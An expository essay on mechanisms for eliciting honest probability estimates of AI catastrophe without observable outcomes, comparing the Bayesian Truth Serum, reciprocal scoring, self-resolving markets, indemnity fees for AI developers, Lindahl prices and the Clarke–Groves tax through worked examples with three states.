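When nobody can observe an outcome, a designer can score each report against what other respondents say. The designer can then pay respondents as soon as the reports are in, before any catastrophe, so the value of money afterwards no longer matters. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind and counts global catastrophic risk among the problems that call for them. Honesty in these schemes can be at best an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy, because each respondent's reward depends on what the others report.

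The simplest scheme pays respondents whose answers match. Lehmann gives the example of two people labelling a picture of a lynx. One recognises it as an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, and so writes "lynx". States reporting probabilities would do the same. Suppose state A believes the probability is 10% but expects B and C to report 4% and 1%. If A pays a penalty based on the squared distance between its report and the average of the other two, its best report is 2.5%. The designer learns what A expects the others to say instead of what A believes.

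### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Each respondent picks an answer from a fixed list and predicts what share of the group will pick each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the scoring. If a share *x* of respondents give an answer, and the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it is *y*, those who gave it score ln(*x*/*y*). A logarithmic rule scores the predictions as well, so a respondent's total is

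ln(*x*/*y*) for its own answer + α × the sum over all answers of *x* ln(*q*/*x*),

where *q* is the share it predicted for an answer and α is a weight. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 5%. Everyone starts from the same view, which is that the evidence is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, 60% of respondents will privately conclude yes, and if it is reassuring, 20% will. A respondent who concludes yes takes this as a sign that the evidence is alarming. By Bayes' rule it raises the chance of that to 75%, and it predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. A respondent who concludes no lowers the chance to a third and predicts 33%. In a large group of honest respondents, the answers then score as follows:

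| Answer | Score if the evidence is alarming | Score if it is reassuring | Average for someone who believes yes | Average for someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Respondents who believe yes and those who believe no both do best by telling the truth. Someone who believes yes predicts that 50% of respondents will answer "yes" and knows that those who disagree predict a lower share, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction.

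The proof assumes that respondents share a prior (the view they hold before consulting their private evidence), that those with the same evidence reach the same conclusion, and that the group is so large that no single answer changes the shares. Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people who agree on the answer often make different predictions. The honesty result also holds in finite groups that are large enough, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), but the size needed depends on the prior, which the designer does not know. Lehmann describes variants that work with as few as two or three respondents, though the simplest accept only yes-or-no answers.

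The fixed list also creates a difficulty for a group that wants probabilities, because the group has to divide them into bands. In one survey of energy-price forecasts that Lehmann re-examined, experts scored well if they predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by at least 51%, but scored below zero if they predicted a rise in between. He takes this as a sign that the assumptions had failed.

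### Does the truth serum make people honest?

Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the truth-serum groups, the third of participants with the highest scores won $25 each, while in the other groups the winners were chosen at random. People in the truth-serum groups claimed to recognise fewer of the fake items and about as many of the real ones, even when exaggerating earned them money.

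However, the experimenters had told participants that honesty would raise their scores. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most tests of the truth serum measure the effect of that statement rather than the effect of the scoring rule. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments provides better evidence. Participants saw their running scores without any explanation, and they claimed to recognize fewer fake items as the survey went on.

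People who understand their payments can also learn to lie. Lehmann describes an experiment on peer prediction, a closely related method that pays respondents for reports that help predict someone else's. Participants saw their possible earnings and played many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a comparison group paid a fixed fee stayed more honest. Governments would resemble these participants more than survey respondents who trust a professor's assurance that honesty pays best.

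### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two groups and pays each forecaster according to how close they come to the other group's median. In the paper's model, each forecaster receives one unbiased piece of evidence and has nothing else to base a view on, so their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about what the others will say.

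Their first study tested whether this method loses accuracy on questions whose answers soon become known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on Brier scores, and another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group could win the prizes only by lottery. In the table, lower errors are better, and zero is the control group's mean.

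| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring matched Brier scoring on central forecasts and did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03). It beat the control group on both. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of better forecasters, whom the researchers scored on real outcomes. The study therefore shows that people work harder when scored against a trusted panel, but it did not test two groups that score each other.

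In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both favoured a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save over 40,000 lives according to the combined forecasts. The study had no comparison group. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy, since the combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged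 only 15%.

There have been few later tests. Lehmann cites a 2025 experiment on low-probability events, in which scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts most accurately put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the least accurate 20% put it at 7%. The best predictors of others' forecasts may have understood the arguments better. They may also have assumed that others thought as they did, which improves predictions most when the forecaster's own view is typical.

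No one in these studies had to pay more for giving a higher estimate. Suppose each state pays a levy of *c* per unit of probability it reports, plus *k* times the squared distance between its report and the average of a large panel. A share *h* of the panel is independent and honest, and the rest are states that shade by the same amount, *s*. If a state expects honest respondents to agree with it on average, it expects the panel's average to be its own belief *p* minus (1 − *h*)*s*. Its best report is therefore

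*p* − (1 − *h*)*s* − *c*/(2*k*),

and setting this equal to *p* − *s* gives

*s* = *c*/(2*kh*).

With a fully independent panel, states shade their reports by the same amount as under the Brier rule, but the penalties are far smaller. At the earlier levy of $20bn per percentage point and a weight of $100 trillion, each state shades by one point. A state that reports five points above the panel's average owes $250bn, whereas under the Brier rule it could owe $81 trillion after a catastrophe. If half the panel is independent, the shading doubles to two points. If nobody is independent, no weight is large enough to stop every report from falling to zero, because each state expects the others to shade, matches them and shades a little more.

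### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have respondents forecast in sequence. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts before making their own, and after each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome. If it is *r*, a respondent who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* earns a multiple of

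*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

When scores are multiplied by $1,000, someone who moves the market from 5% to 8% gains about $13 if it closes at 9% and loses about $12 if it closes at 4%.

Scoring a report against later reports works only if later respondents bring enough evidence of their own. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a respondent who believes the probability is 49% is followed by someone who knows almost nothing. If the first respondent claims 99%, the second believes it and also reports about 99%. Under a simple score for agreement, the first respondent gets −0.055 for lying and would get −0.693 for telling the truth, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. The designer therefore pays the last few respondents a flat fee and scores only those with enough others after them.

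The number of later respondents needed to guarantee honesty depends on the evidence. If each respondent holds one of two possible signals, and the signal is correct 80% of the time, the theorem guarantees honesty with six later respondents. Finer evidence makes small lies easier to get away with, so the theorem requires more respondents. With four possible signals, whose probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% if the event is coming and the reverse if it is not, it requires 53.

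The theorem also assumes that respondents share a prior, care only about their average payment, and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. Governments that read the same research and share intelligence would not meet the independence condition. The design does discourage empty agreement, since respondents who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on the design. Lehmann describes a test of an earlier design, in which a market that settled on its closing price estimated the share of black balls in an urn as well as an ordinary market did. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed.

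### Trout's indemnity fees for AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using the truth serum to set the price of government insurance against AI catastrophes. No developer could pay for such a catastrophe after it happened, so he wants the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge for the risk in advance. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay an indemnity fee for each training run. Trout wants this fee to fall when the developer's risk falls. American nuclear operators, by contrast, have paid for government indemnity according to their plants' maximum power output, so their fees gave them no reason to run the plants more safely.

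A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would estimate the probabilities. It might ask how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a given disaster within a set period. The respondents would include independent experts, insurers, public agencies and the developers, because developers know things outsiders do not. The truth serum would score their answers, and the resulting fee scale would hold until the next survey. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model. The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding most to projects that attract many contributors. Trout prefers this approach to making developers liable for related harms because he thinks liability would send them a weaker signal.

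Suppose the agency estimates that a disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm, and the survey yields a 0.1% chance that one training run causes it. The fee is then $1bn, and lowering the estimate by 0.01 percentage points saves the developer $100m. Trout recognises that developers have a reason to understate the risk and will expect their competitors to understate it too.

One of his answers is to increase the truth serum's rewards dramatically. In the worked case above, someone who believes "yes" scores 0.30 points more by saying so. If a false "no" saved a developer $30m in fees, each point would have to be worth about $100m to offset that. An honest developer would then lose $59m if the evidence turned out to be reassuring. Large companies could bear that loss, but few independent experts could, so the higher stakes would have to apply to developers alone. Larger rewards also strengthen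 whatever incentive the scores create, which is an incentive to lie if enough other respondents are lying.

Trout would therefore make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent. How large the majority must be depends on what respondents expect. Suppose they all make the same predictions as in the worked case, but some answer no regardless of what they believe. If more than about 14% of the group do this, a developer who knows it and believes yes scores better by saying no, even with no fee at stake. If the others foresee the lying and adjust their predictions, honest answers still score better, but their advantage falls from 0.30 points to 0.17 when half the group lies.

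Large panels are feasible. The MIT survey cited earlier, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), kept 214 of its 272 experts through three rounds, but it included people from industry. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts know both a field of risk and AI development. Excluding those with a financial interest would leave even fewer.

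An independent majority also undermines the reason for including developers, which is that they may know things outsiders don't. If only one company knows that its model has a dangerous ability, outsiders' answers will not reflect that knowledge, so the company cannot expect an honest answer to be surprisingly common. *Divide and Confer* (2025) makes the general point that checking sources against each other works best when their information overlaps so much that each source is largely dispensable.

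Respondents' predictions must also come from their private evidence rather than a recent poll. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But the Forecasting Research Institute and others already publish experts' estimates of AI risk. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that public information about how people answer shrinks the advantage of honesty towards zero.

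### Leaving a participant's report out of its own bill

Trout's most promising answer is to ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. The developer's report then cannot change its fee, so even a small reward for accuracy could lead it to report honestly. This suits an indemnity fee, which is meant to cover the harm a developer may do to others, because others can estimate that harm.

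The developer's report still affects what its competitors pay. Suppose each of two developers owes $50m if the other reports a low risk and $100m if the other reports a high one. Each also gains 20 cents in extra business for every dollar its rival pays. Reporting a high risk raises the rival's payment by $50m, so a developer gains $10m by doing so, whatever the rival reports. Both therefore report a high risk and pay $100m each, although both would be better off if both reported a low one. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma and relies on it to break up collusion.

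It discourages joint understatement but rewards high reports whether or not they are sincere. The truth serum must still outweigh the $10m a developer gains by exaggerating. Leaving a developer's own estimate out of its fee does help, because the truth serum would otherwise have to outweigh the $50m the developer could save by reporting low. A few companies surveyed together every year might still learn to report low, since each could punish a rival's high report the next time. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But if developers coordinate without communicating, a whistleblower has nothing to reveal, and their low reports look just like sincere ones.

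If each state's levy depends only on the other states' reports, the state that reports the lowest risk pays the most. Suppose A, B and C each pay $20bn for every percentage point in the average of the other two reports and split the rest of the $600bn cost equally. If all three are honest, the levies are $50bn for A, $110bn for B and $140bn for C, and each also owes $100bn for the rest. C, which fears a catastrophe least, pays $240bn for a programme worth $50bn to it, and B pays $210bn for one worth $200bn, so both would refuse to join.

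A's report also affects A's own bill. If A reports 25% instead of 10%, the levies on B and C rise to $260bn and $290bn. Together with A's $50bn, they cover the whole cost, leaving nothing to split, and A saves $100bn. To prevent this, the group would have to keep the extra revenue away from A, which conflicts with budget balance.

### Three states scoring one another

The self-resolving market cannot work with only three states, even in its easiest case, because no state has six others after it. Private information is also harder to draw out with so few states. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds an obscure but useful article and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. If that team has 50 people, the chance that they all miss the article is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. If there are only two other states, the chance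 that both miss it is 81%, so a state that wants to match them should ignore the article.

Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. In another example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters who earn a prize for agreeing can settle on a careless answer as easily as on a careful one. Their remedy is for everyone to know that at least one forecaster will always work in good faith, but A, B and C have no reason to believe that of each other. Under the truth serum, if all three answer "no" and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. Honest answers would not raise the total, because the group's scores sum to zero when α is 1, so if a "yes" costs money, all three prefer to lie.

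*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how many respondents must collude to gain from lying. In two examples with 100 respondents, the thresholds are 28 and 45. The thresholds grow in proportion to the size of the group, so among three states, two colluding would be enough.

The states may not share a prior either. A could believe 10% and C 1% because they weigh the same public evidence differently, in which case A can infer little from its own belief about what C will report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that reports can still be approximately honest despite such differences if the respondents' priors come from a common distribution, but only when there are many respondents.

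Finally, the reward for honesty would have to exceed what a state saves by under-reporting. Under the proportional rule, A saves $50bn by reporting 7% instead of 10%. For an advantage of 0.30 points to outweigh that, each point would have to be worth about $164bn. An honest state could then lose about $97bn because the evidence turned out to be reassuring, which is almost twice what the whole programme is worth to C. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that existing methods of this kind assume a respondent's utility is a linear function of its score. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a finance ministry facing a possible loss of $97bn.

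## Lindahl prices based on reported risk

Lindahl prices are a way of financing public goods that the economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919. A state that reports a low risk pays less, but its report also shrinks the programme that protects it. This gives it a reason not to understate the risk. A scoring scheme instead needs a separate reward for honesty, large enough to outweigh whatever a state saves by lying.

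Lindahl prices need a good that can be provided in different amounts, so the all-or-nothing programme has to become scalable. Suppose A, B and C can spend any sum on safety, and each $600bn halves the remaining risk. Spending $600bn leaves half the risk, as before, and spending $1,200bn leaves a quarter. The illustrative losses of $10 trillion each and beliefs of 10%, 4% and 1% stay the same.

### One level of spending, three prices

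A Lindahl price is a personal price for a public good, equal to what one more unit is worth to the participant who pays it. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) describes a procedure that assigns each participant a share of the cost of every unit. Participants then say how much of the good they want at their shares. The shares are Lindahl prices when everyone asks for the same amount.

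If each state paid a third of every dollar, they would disagree on total spending, with A wanting $1,076bn, B $283bn and C nothing. If A paid 66.7 cents of each dollar, B 26.7 cents and C 6.7 cents, all three would want $476bn.

That amount is also efficient, by a condition named after the economist Paul Samuelson. With an ordinary good, each buyer's marginal value should equal the marginal cost. With a public good everyone benefits from the same unit, so the marginal values should add up to the marginal cost. Let *R* be the sum of the three reported probabilities and *S* the spending in billions of dollars. One more dollar of spending is then worth, to the three together,

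10,000 × *R* × (ln 2 ÷ 600) × 2^(−*S*/600) dollars.

Setting this equal to one dollar gives

*S* = 866 × ln(*R* ÷ 8.66%),

and the fraction of the risk that remains is 8.66% ÷ *R*. Honest reports add up to 15%, so the states spend $476bn and remove about 42% of the risk. If the reports add up to less than 8.66%, even the first dollar is not worth spending.

| State | Share of each dollar | Payment | Worth of the protection | Net gain |
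|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | $317bn | $423bn | $106bn |
| B | 26.7% | $127bn | $169bn | $42bn |
| C | 6.7% | $32bn | $42bn | $11bn |

Lindahl prices are appealing as a fair way to divide the cost because each state pays about 75 cents for every dollar of protection it believes it is getting, and no state wants a larger or smaller programme. A price can also be negative. In the experiment by Van Essen and colleagues, one participant wanted less of the good than the group bought, and its Lindahl tax was −18 experimental dollars, so it was owed money. A state that thought the last part of a safety programme did more harm than good would likewise be compensated.

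*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods* (2025) bases the claim of fairness on the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by breaking away and using only its own money. A and B together gain $148bn under Lindahl prices and could gain only $118bn on their own. But the core does not rule out free-riding. If C left and A and B carried on, C would get $38bn of protection for free, which is more than its net gain of $11bn as a member.

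### Why honest reports do not survive

Lindahl's procedure assumes that participants take their prices as given. If a state's reported probability determines its price, the state can lower the price by reporting a lower probability.

A always gains by slightly understating the risk. When A reports honestly, the last dollar of spending gives it 67 cents of protection and costs it 67 cents, so A loses almost nothing if spending falls slightly. But a lower report also reduces what A pays towards every other dollar. If A reports 9%, its share drops from 66.7% to 64.3% of a programme that still costs $416bn.

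To find the best lie, let *r* be A's report and *Q* the sum of the other two, so that *R* = *r* + *Q*. A's net gain in billions of dollars is

1,000 × (1 − 8.66% ÷ *R*) − (*r* ÷ *R*) × *S*.

The first term is the value of the protection at A's true belief, and the second is A's bill. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero and simplifying gives

*r* = 10% − *Q* × ln(*R* ÷ 8.66%).

If B and C are honest, *Q* is 5%, and a report of 8% solves the equation almost exactly, because the logarithm is then about 0.41 and 10 minus 5 × 0.41 is about 8. Spending falls from $476bn to $352bn, and A's payment falls from $317bn to $217bn. A loses $89bn of protection but saves $101bn, a net gain of about $12bn. B loses $17bn and C loses $4bn.

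The formula also implies that the states that fear a catastrophe least have the most reason to shade their reports, because the amount of shading grows with *Q*, which is what the others report. B's best reply to honest partners is to report 0.7% instead of 4%, and C's is to report zero. If all three states choose their best reports against one another, the result is much worse than when only A shades.

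| | All honest | Only A shades | All shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of A, B and C | 10%, 4%, 1% | 8%, 4%, 1% | 9.6%, 1.6%, 0% |
| Total spending | $476bn | $352bn | $220bn |
| A's payment | $317bn | $217bn | $189bn |
| A's net gain | $106bn | $118bn | $35bn |
| B's net gain | $42bn | $25bn | $59bn |
| C's net gain | $11bn | $6bn | $22bn |

In the last column, A reports almost honestly because its partners report so little that it can hardly free-ride on them. A pays 86% of the bill. B and C are better off than under universal honesty, so an appeal to the common interest would not persuade them to return to honest reporting. The joint gain falls by about a quarter.

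Samuelson made the general objection in 1954 that a person can pretend not to want a public good and still enjoy whatever the others buy, which isn't possible with a private good such as bread. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, recall that economists believed for years that no decentralised procedure could supply public goods efficiently and be compatible with individual incentives.

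### Reaching Lindahl's outcome by another route

In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard got around the objection by requiring only a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing its choice alone, rather than a dominant strategy. Each participant reports one number, the amount it wants to add to the total, and pays an equal share of the cost plus a charge that rises with the square of the distance between its number and the average of the others' numbers. A last term, based on how much the others' numbers differ from one another, makes the payments add up exactly to the cost. *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (Ledyard and Groves, 1980) states that the outcome is efficient if people take the prices of ordinary goods as given and choose their reports as in a Nash equilibrium.

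An efficient outcome can still be unacceptable to some participants. When the charge for departing from the average is large, the participants share the cost almost equally. A, B and C would each pay about $159bn, and C would lose $116bn by its own estimate.

*Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (Leo Hurwicz, 1979) introduced rules whose equilibria produce Lindahl prices. *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* (Walker, 1981) introduced one that is easier to follow. Participants are arranged in a circle, and each requests an amount, which may be negative. The group buys the sum of the requests. Each participant's price is an equal share of the cost plus the difference between two other participants' requests. A participant's request does not affect its own price, so it can only use the request to move the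 total to the level it wants at that price, which is how Lindahl assumed participants would behave.

In the three-state example, let A's price be 33.3 cents per dollar of spending, plus one cent for every $6bn by which C's request exceeds B's. B's price depends in the same way on A's request minus C's, and C's price on B's request minus A's. In equilibrium, A requests about $199bn, B about $39bn and C about $239bn, which produces the Lindahl prices and $476bn of spending.

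C, which fears a catastrophe least, makes the largest request. If the states' order round the circle were reversed, the requests would be about $119bn, $279bn and $79bn, but spending and payments would not change. The requests are not statements of belief. An observer could work out the states' beliefs afterwards, but only if the states have reached the equilibrium. In that case, a state content to pay 67 cents for the last dollar of a $476bn programme must put the risk at 10%.

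To go straight to the equilibrium, the states would need to know one another's beliefs. If C believed 2% instead of 1%, B's equilibrium request would double to about $77bn, although nothing about B had changed. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) makes the general point that when a participant's equilibrium message varies with the others' private characteristics, the participant has to take those characteristics into account. A dominant-strategy tax such as Clarke–Groves does not have this problem. Under the Lindahl mechanism, the states would already need the information it was supposed to elicit, unless they could find the equilibrium by trial and error.

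### Trial and error in the laboratory

Experiments on these rules let participants play repeatedly. Chen and Plott had groups of five students use the Groves–Ledyard rule for 25 paid rounds at a time. The groups achieved 91.1% of the possible value when the charge for departing from the average was light and 97.7% when it was a hundred times heavier. Under the heavy charge, all five equilibrium messages were practically the same number, even though one participant disliked the good and others valued it highly. The heavier charge therefore improved the outcome but made the messages less informative about what each participant wanted. The rule can leave people worse off for taking part, so the experimenters gave every participant some money at the start.

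Healy compared five rules over 50 rounds, telling participants only their own values. Participants mostly chose the best reply to the others' average choice over the last few rounds. This brought them close to equilibrium under the Groves–Ledyard rule but not under Walker's, because there each best reply overshot and set off further corrections. In 38 of the 50 rounds, the average result under Walker's rule was not significantly better than if participants had bought none of the good.

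Van Essen and colleagues tested Walker's rule against two designed to be more stable, one by Kim (1993) and one by Chen (2002). Under Kim's and Chen's rules, participants also predict the total, and wrong predictions add to the charges. Each group of three used one rule for 40 rounds. The best possible outcome was worth 243 experimental dollars to a group, with Lindahl taxes of 36, −18 and 90 for its three members. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds.

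| Rule | Share of possible gain, before budget errors | Distance from the Lindahl taxes | Budget surplus or deficit | Participants left worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 26% | 97 | 0 | about 30% |
| Kim | 77% | 30 | 48 | about 5% |
| Chen | 78% | 408 | 971 | about 40% |

Chen's rule brought requests closest to equilibrium, but its charges were so high that the average budget error was four times the good's maximum possible value. Kim's rule did better on nearly every measure. Still, Van Essen and Walker note in *Are We There Yet?* (2018) that no group reached the Lindahl outcome in 1,080 plays across the three rules.

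*A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (2015) proposes an alternative in which each participant names a quantity and the most they will pay per unit. If the proposed prices together cover the cost, the group buys the smallest quantity proposed and returns any excess equally. Otherwise, it buys nothing. The budget always balances and nobody pays more than they offered, but the Lindahl outcome is only one of many equilibria. It is the only one that no group of participants could improve on together.

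In the test, groups earned an average of 175 of the possible 243 dollars, and fewer than 1% of proposals exposed the proposer to a loss. Nine of the 27 groups settled into a lasting equilibrium, but they bought six or seven units instead of the efficient nine.

This design suits sovereign states better than the others do, since a state that proposes only terms it finds acceptable is never worse off than with no programme. It also lets C stop the whole programme by proposing zero. But that gives C a reason to contribute only if A and B would then abandon the programme, and with scalable spending they would do better to continue without C. States also would not have 40 rounds in which to learn. A safety fund that set its budget once a year would take four decades to complete them, and mistakes in the early rounds would waste money and reduce protection.

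### Should a mistaken belief lower the bill?

Suppose a mechanism obtained honest reports and charged Lindahl prices. C would pay a fifteenth of the cost because it believes the risk is 1%. A state that believed the risk was 10% but stood to lose only $1 trillion would pay the same share, because a Lindahl price depends only on the product of the believed risk and the potential loss. That state has less to protect, whereas C has as much to protect as A and, if A is right about the risk, is wrong about how much it benefits from the programme.

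In the example, Lindahl prices set spending as if every state held the average belief of 5%, because the states' losses are equal and spending therefore depends only on the sum of their probabilities. Each state pays according to its own belief. The next table shows what each state would gain or lose from the $476bn programme if the risk were known and the same for all of them.

| True risk | Best level of spending | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain |
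|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,076bn | $106bn | $296bn | $391bn |
| 5% | $476bn | −$106bn | $85bn | $180bn |
| 1% | $0 | −$275bn | −$85bn | $11bn |

C does better than the others in every row. Even if the average belief is exactly right, so that the states spend the right amount, A pays $317bn and C pays $32bn for protection worth $211bn to each. Lindahl's principle was that people should pay in proportion to what they gain, but when their beliefs differ, they pay in proportion to the gains they expect.

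Philosophers and economists have debated the related question of how much weight a group's agreement deserves when its members agree for incompatible reasons. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2016) objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates his idea with two countries that both want to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and denies that it has any normative force. He also distinguishes what people prefer from what is good for them, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking. Lindahl prices are efficient in terms of people's preferences, and C's preference rests on a probability that may be false.

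Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. Everyone must prefer a change given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief at which everyone would prefer it. If one person likes apples and another likes bananas, both gain by swapping, and no outsider has grounds to object, because tastes cannot be wrong. If two people bet on the price of oil because one puts the chance of a rise at two-thirds and the other at one-third, both expect to gain, but at least one of them is mistaken. The bet fails the test because no single probability would lead both to expect a gain. Some deals between people who disagree still pass. In another of the paper's examples, an entrepreneur who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success sells half the profit to an investor who gives it 30%. Both would accept those terms at her probability, so the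 deal does not depend on the disagreement.

The Lindahl programme passes the test because all three states gain at any shared belief above about 7.5%, a range that includes A's belief. Any safety programme with fixed payments will pass if all the states accept it, since protection is worth more when catastrophe is more likely. If C accepts the terms at 1%, for example, it would gain even more from them at 10%. The agreement is therefore not a disguised bet, but the test does not justify how the states divide the cost.

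*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires everyone to be better off under each participant's belief. The Lindahl programme fails this test because at B's 4%, A pays $317bn for $169bn of protection. Dividing the cost differently would not help. At C's 1%, a dollar of safety spending is worth less than 35 cents to the three states together, so any programme must leave someone worse off. For a shared danger, the test effectively gives the most complacent state a veto, which seems too great a drawback to justify ruling out mistaken agreement this way. In the later *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson concede that even the milder test may be too narrow for people who do not hold a single probability, as is probably true of many governments thinking about AI.

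One defence of C's low price is that a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's preferences, so C's 1% deserves the same respect as any other taste. Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but do not accept it, because people consult experts about probabilities, criticise one another's and revise their own, and they don't treat tastes in the same way. A better defence is that nobody can show which state is mistaken. Charging C as if the risk were 10% would treat A's opinion as fact, even though the results of surveys of informed people span almost the whole range between 1% and 10%.

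The need for C's consent limits the correction anyway. C believes the $476bn programme is worth $42bn to it and will not knowingly pay more, so at most another $11bn could come from C, however unfair its discount may be. Using beliefs only to decide how much to spend, and ignoring them when dividing the cost, would not help either. If each state paid a third of whatever spending the reports justified, A would buy protection at half its Lindahl price, and if B and C reported honestly, A would do best to report 25%.

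## The Clarke–Groves tax for a shared safety programme

The Clarke–Groves tax keeps equal cost shares but removes the temptation to exaggerate. A participant who changes the group's decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change imposes on the others. Edward Clarke published the idea in 1971, and Theodore Groves followed in 1973. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, notes that the tax is mathematically equivalent to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do, so they have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

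The programme again costs a fixed $600bn and halves the risk. The three states agree in advance to pay $200bn each if it goes ahead. Each state then reports a probability, which the designer uses to calculate its net value, the programme's worth to that state minus its $200bn share. The programme goes ahead if the three net values add up to zero or more. The designer then repeats the sum three times, leaving out a different state each time. If leaving a state out would reverse the decision, that state is pivotal and pays a tax equal to the others' combined loss from its changing the decision.

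| State | Net value | Net value to the other two | Decision without this state | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$300bn | −$150bn | No programme | $150bn | +$150bn |
| B | $0 | +$150bn | Programme | $0 | $0 |
| C | −$150bn | +$300bn | Programme | $0 | −$150bn |

The net values add up to $150bn, so the programme goes ahead. B and C alone would have rejected it, which makes A pivotal. A pays $350bn in total for protection worth $500bn to it. B and C owe no tax, since the programme would still go ahead if either of their reports were left out.

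### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

Let *v* be a state's true net value and *S* the sum of the net values that the other two report. Write *D* for the decision, which is 1 if the programme goes ahead and 0 if not. After tax, the state's payoff is

*D* × (*v* + *S*) − max(*S*, 0).

If the others would lose $150bn and the programme goes ahead anyway, this comes to *v* − $150bn, the state's net value less its tax. If the others want the programme and get it, the two *S* terms cancel and the state keeps *v*. If the state blocks a programme the others want, it pays them nothing but owes a tax of *S*.

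The state's own report does not appear in the last term, so it can affect only *D*. The state wants *D* to be 1 when *v* + *S* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The group sets *D* by the same test, using the reported net value in place of *v*. An honest report therefore leads the group to the decision the state wants, given the tax. This holds for every *S*, even one that results from others lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

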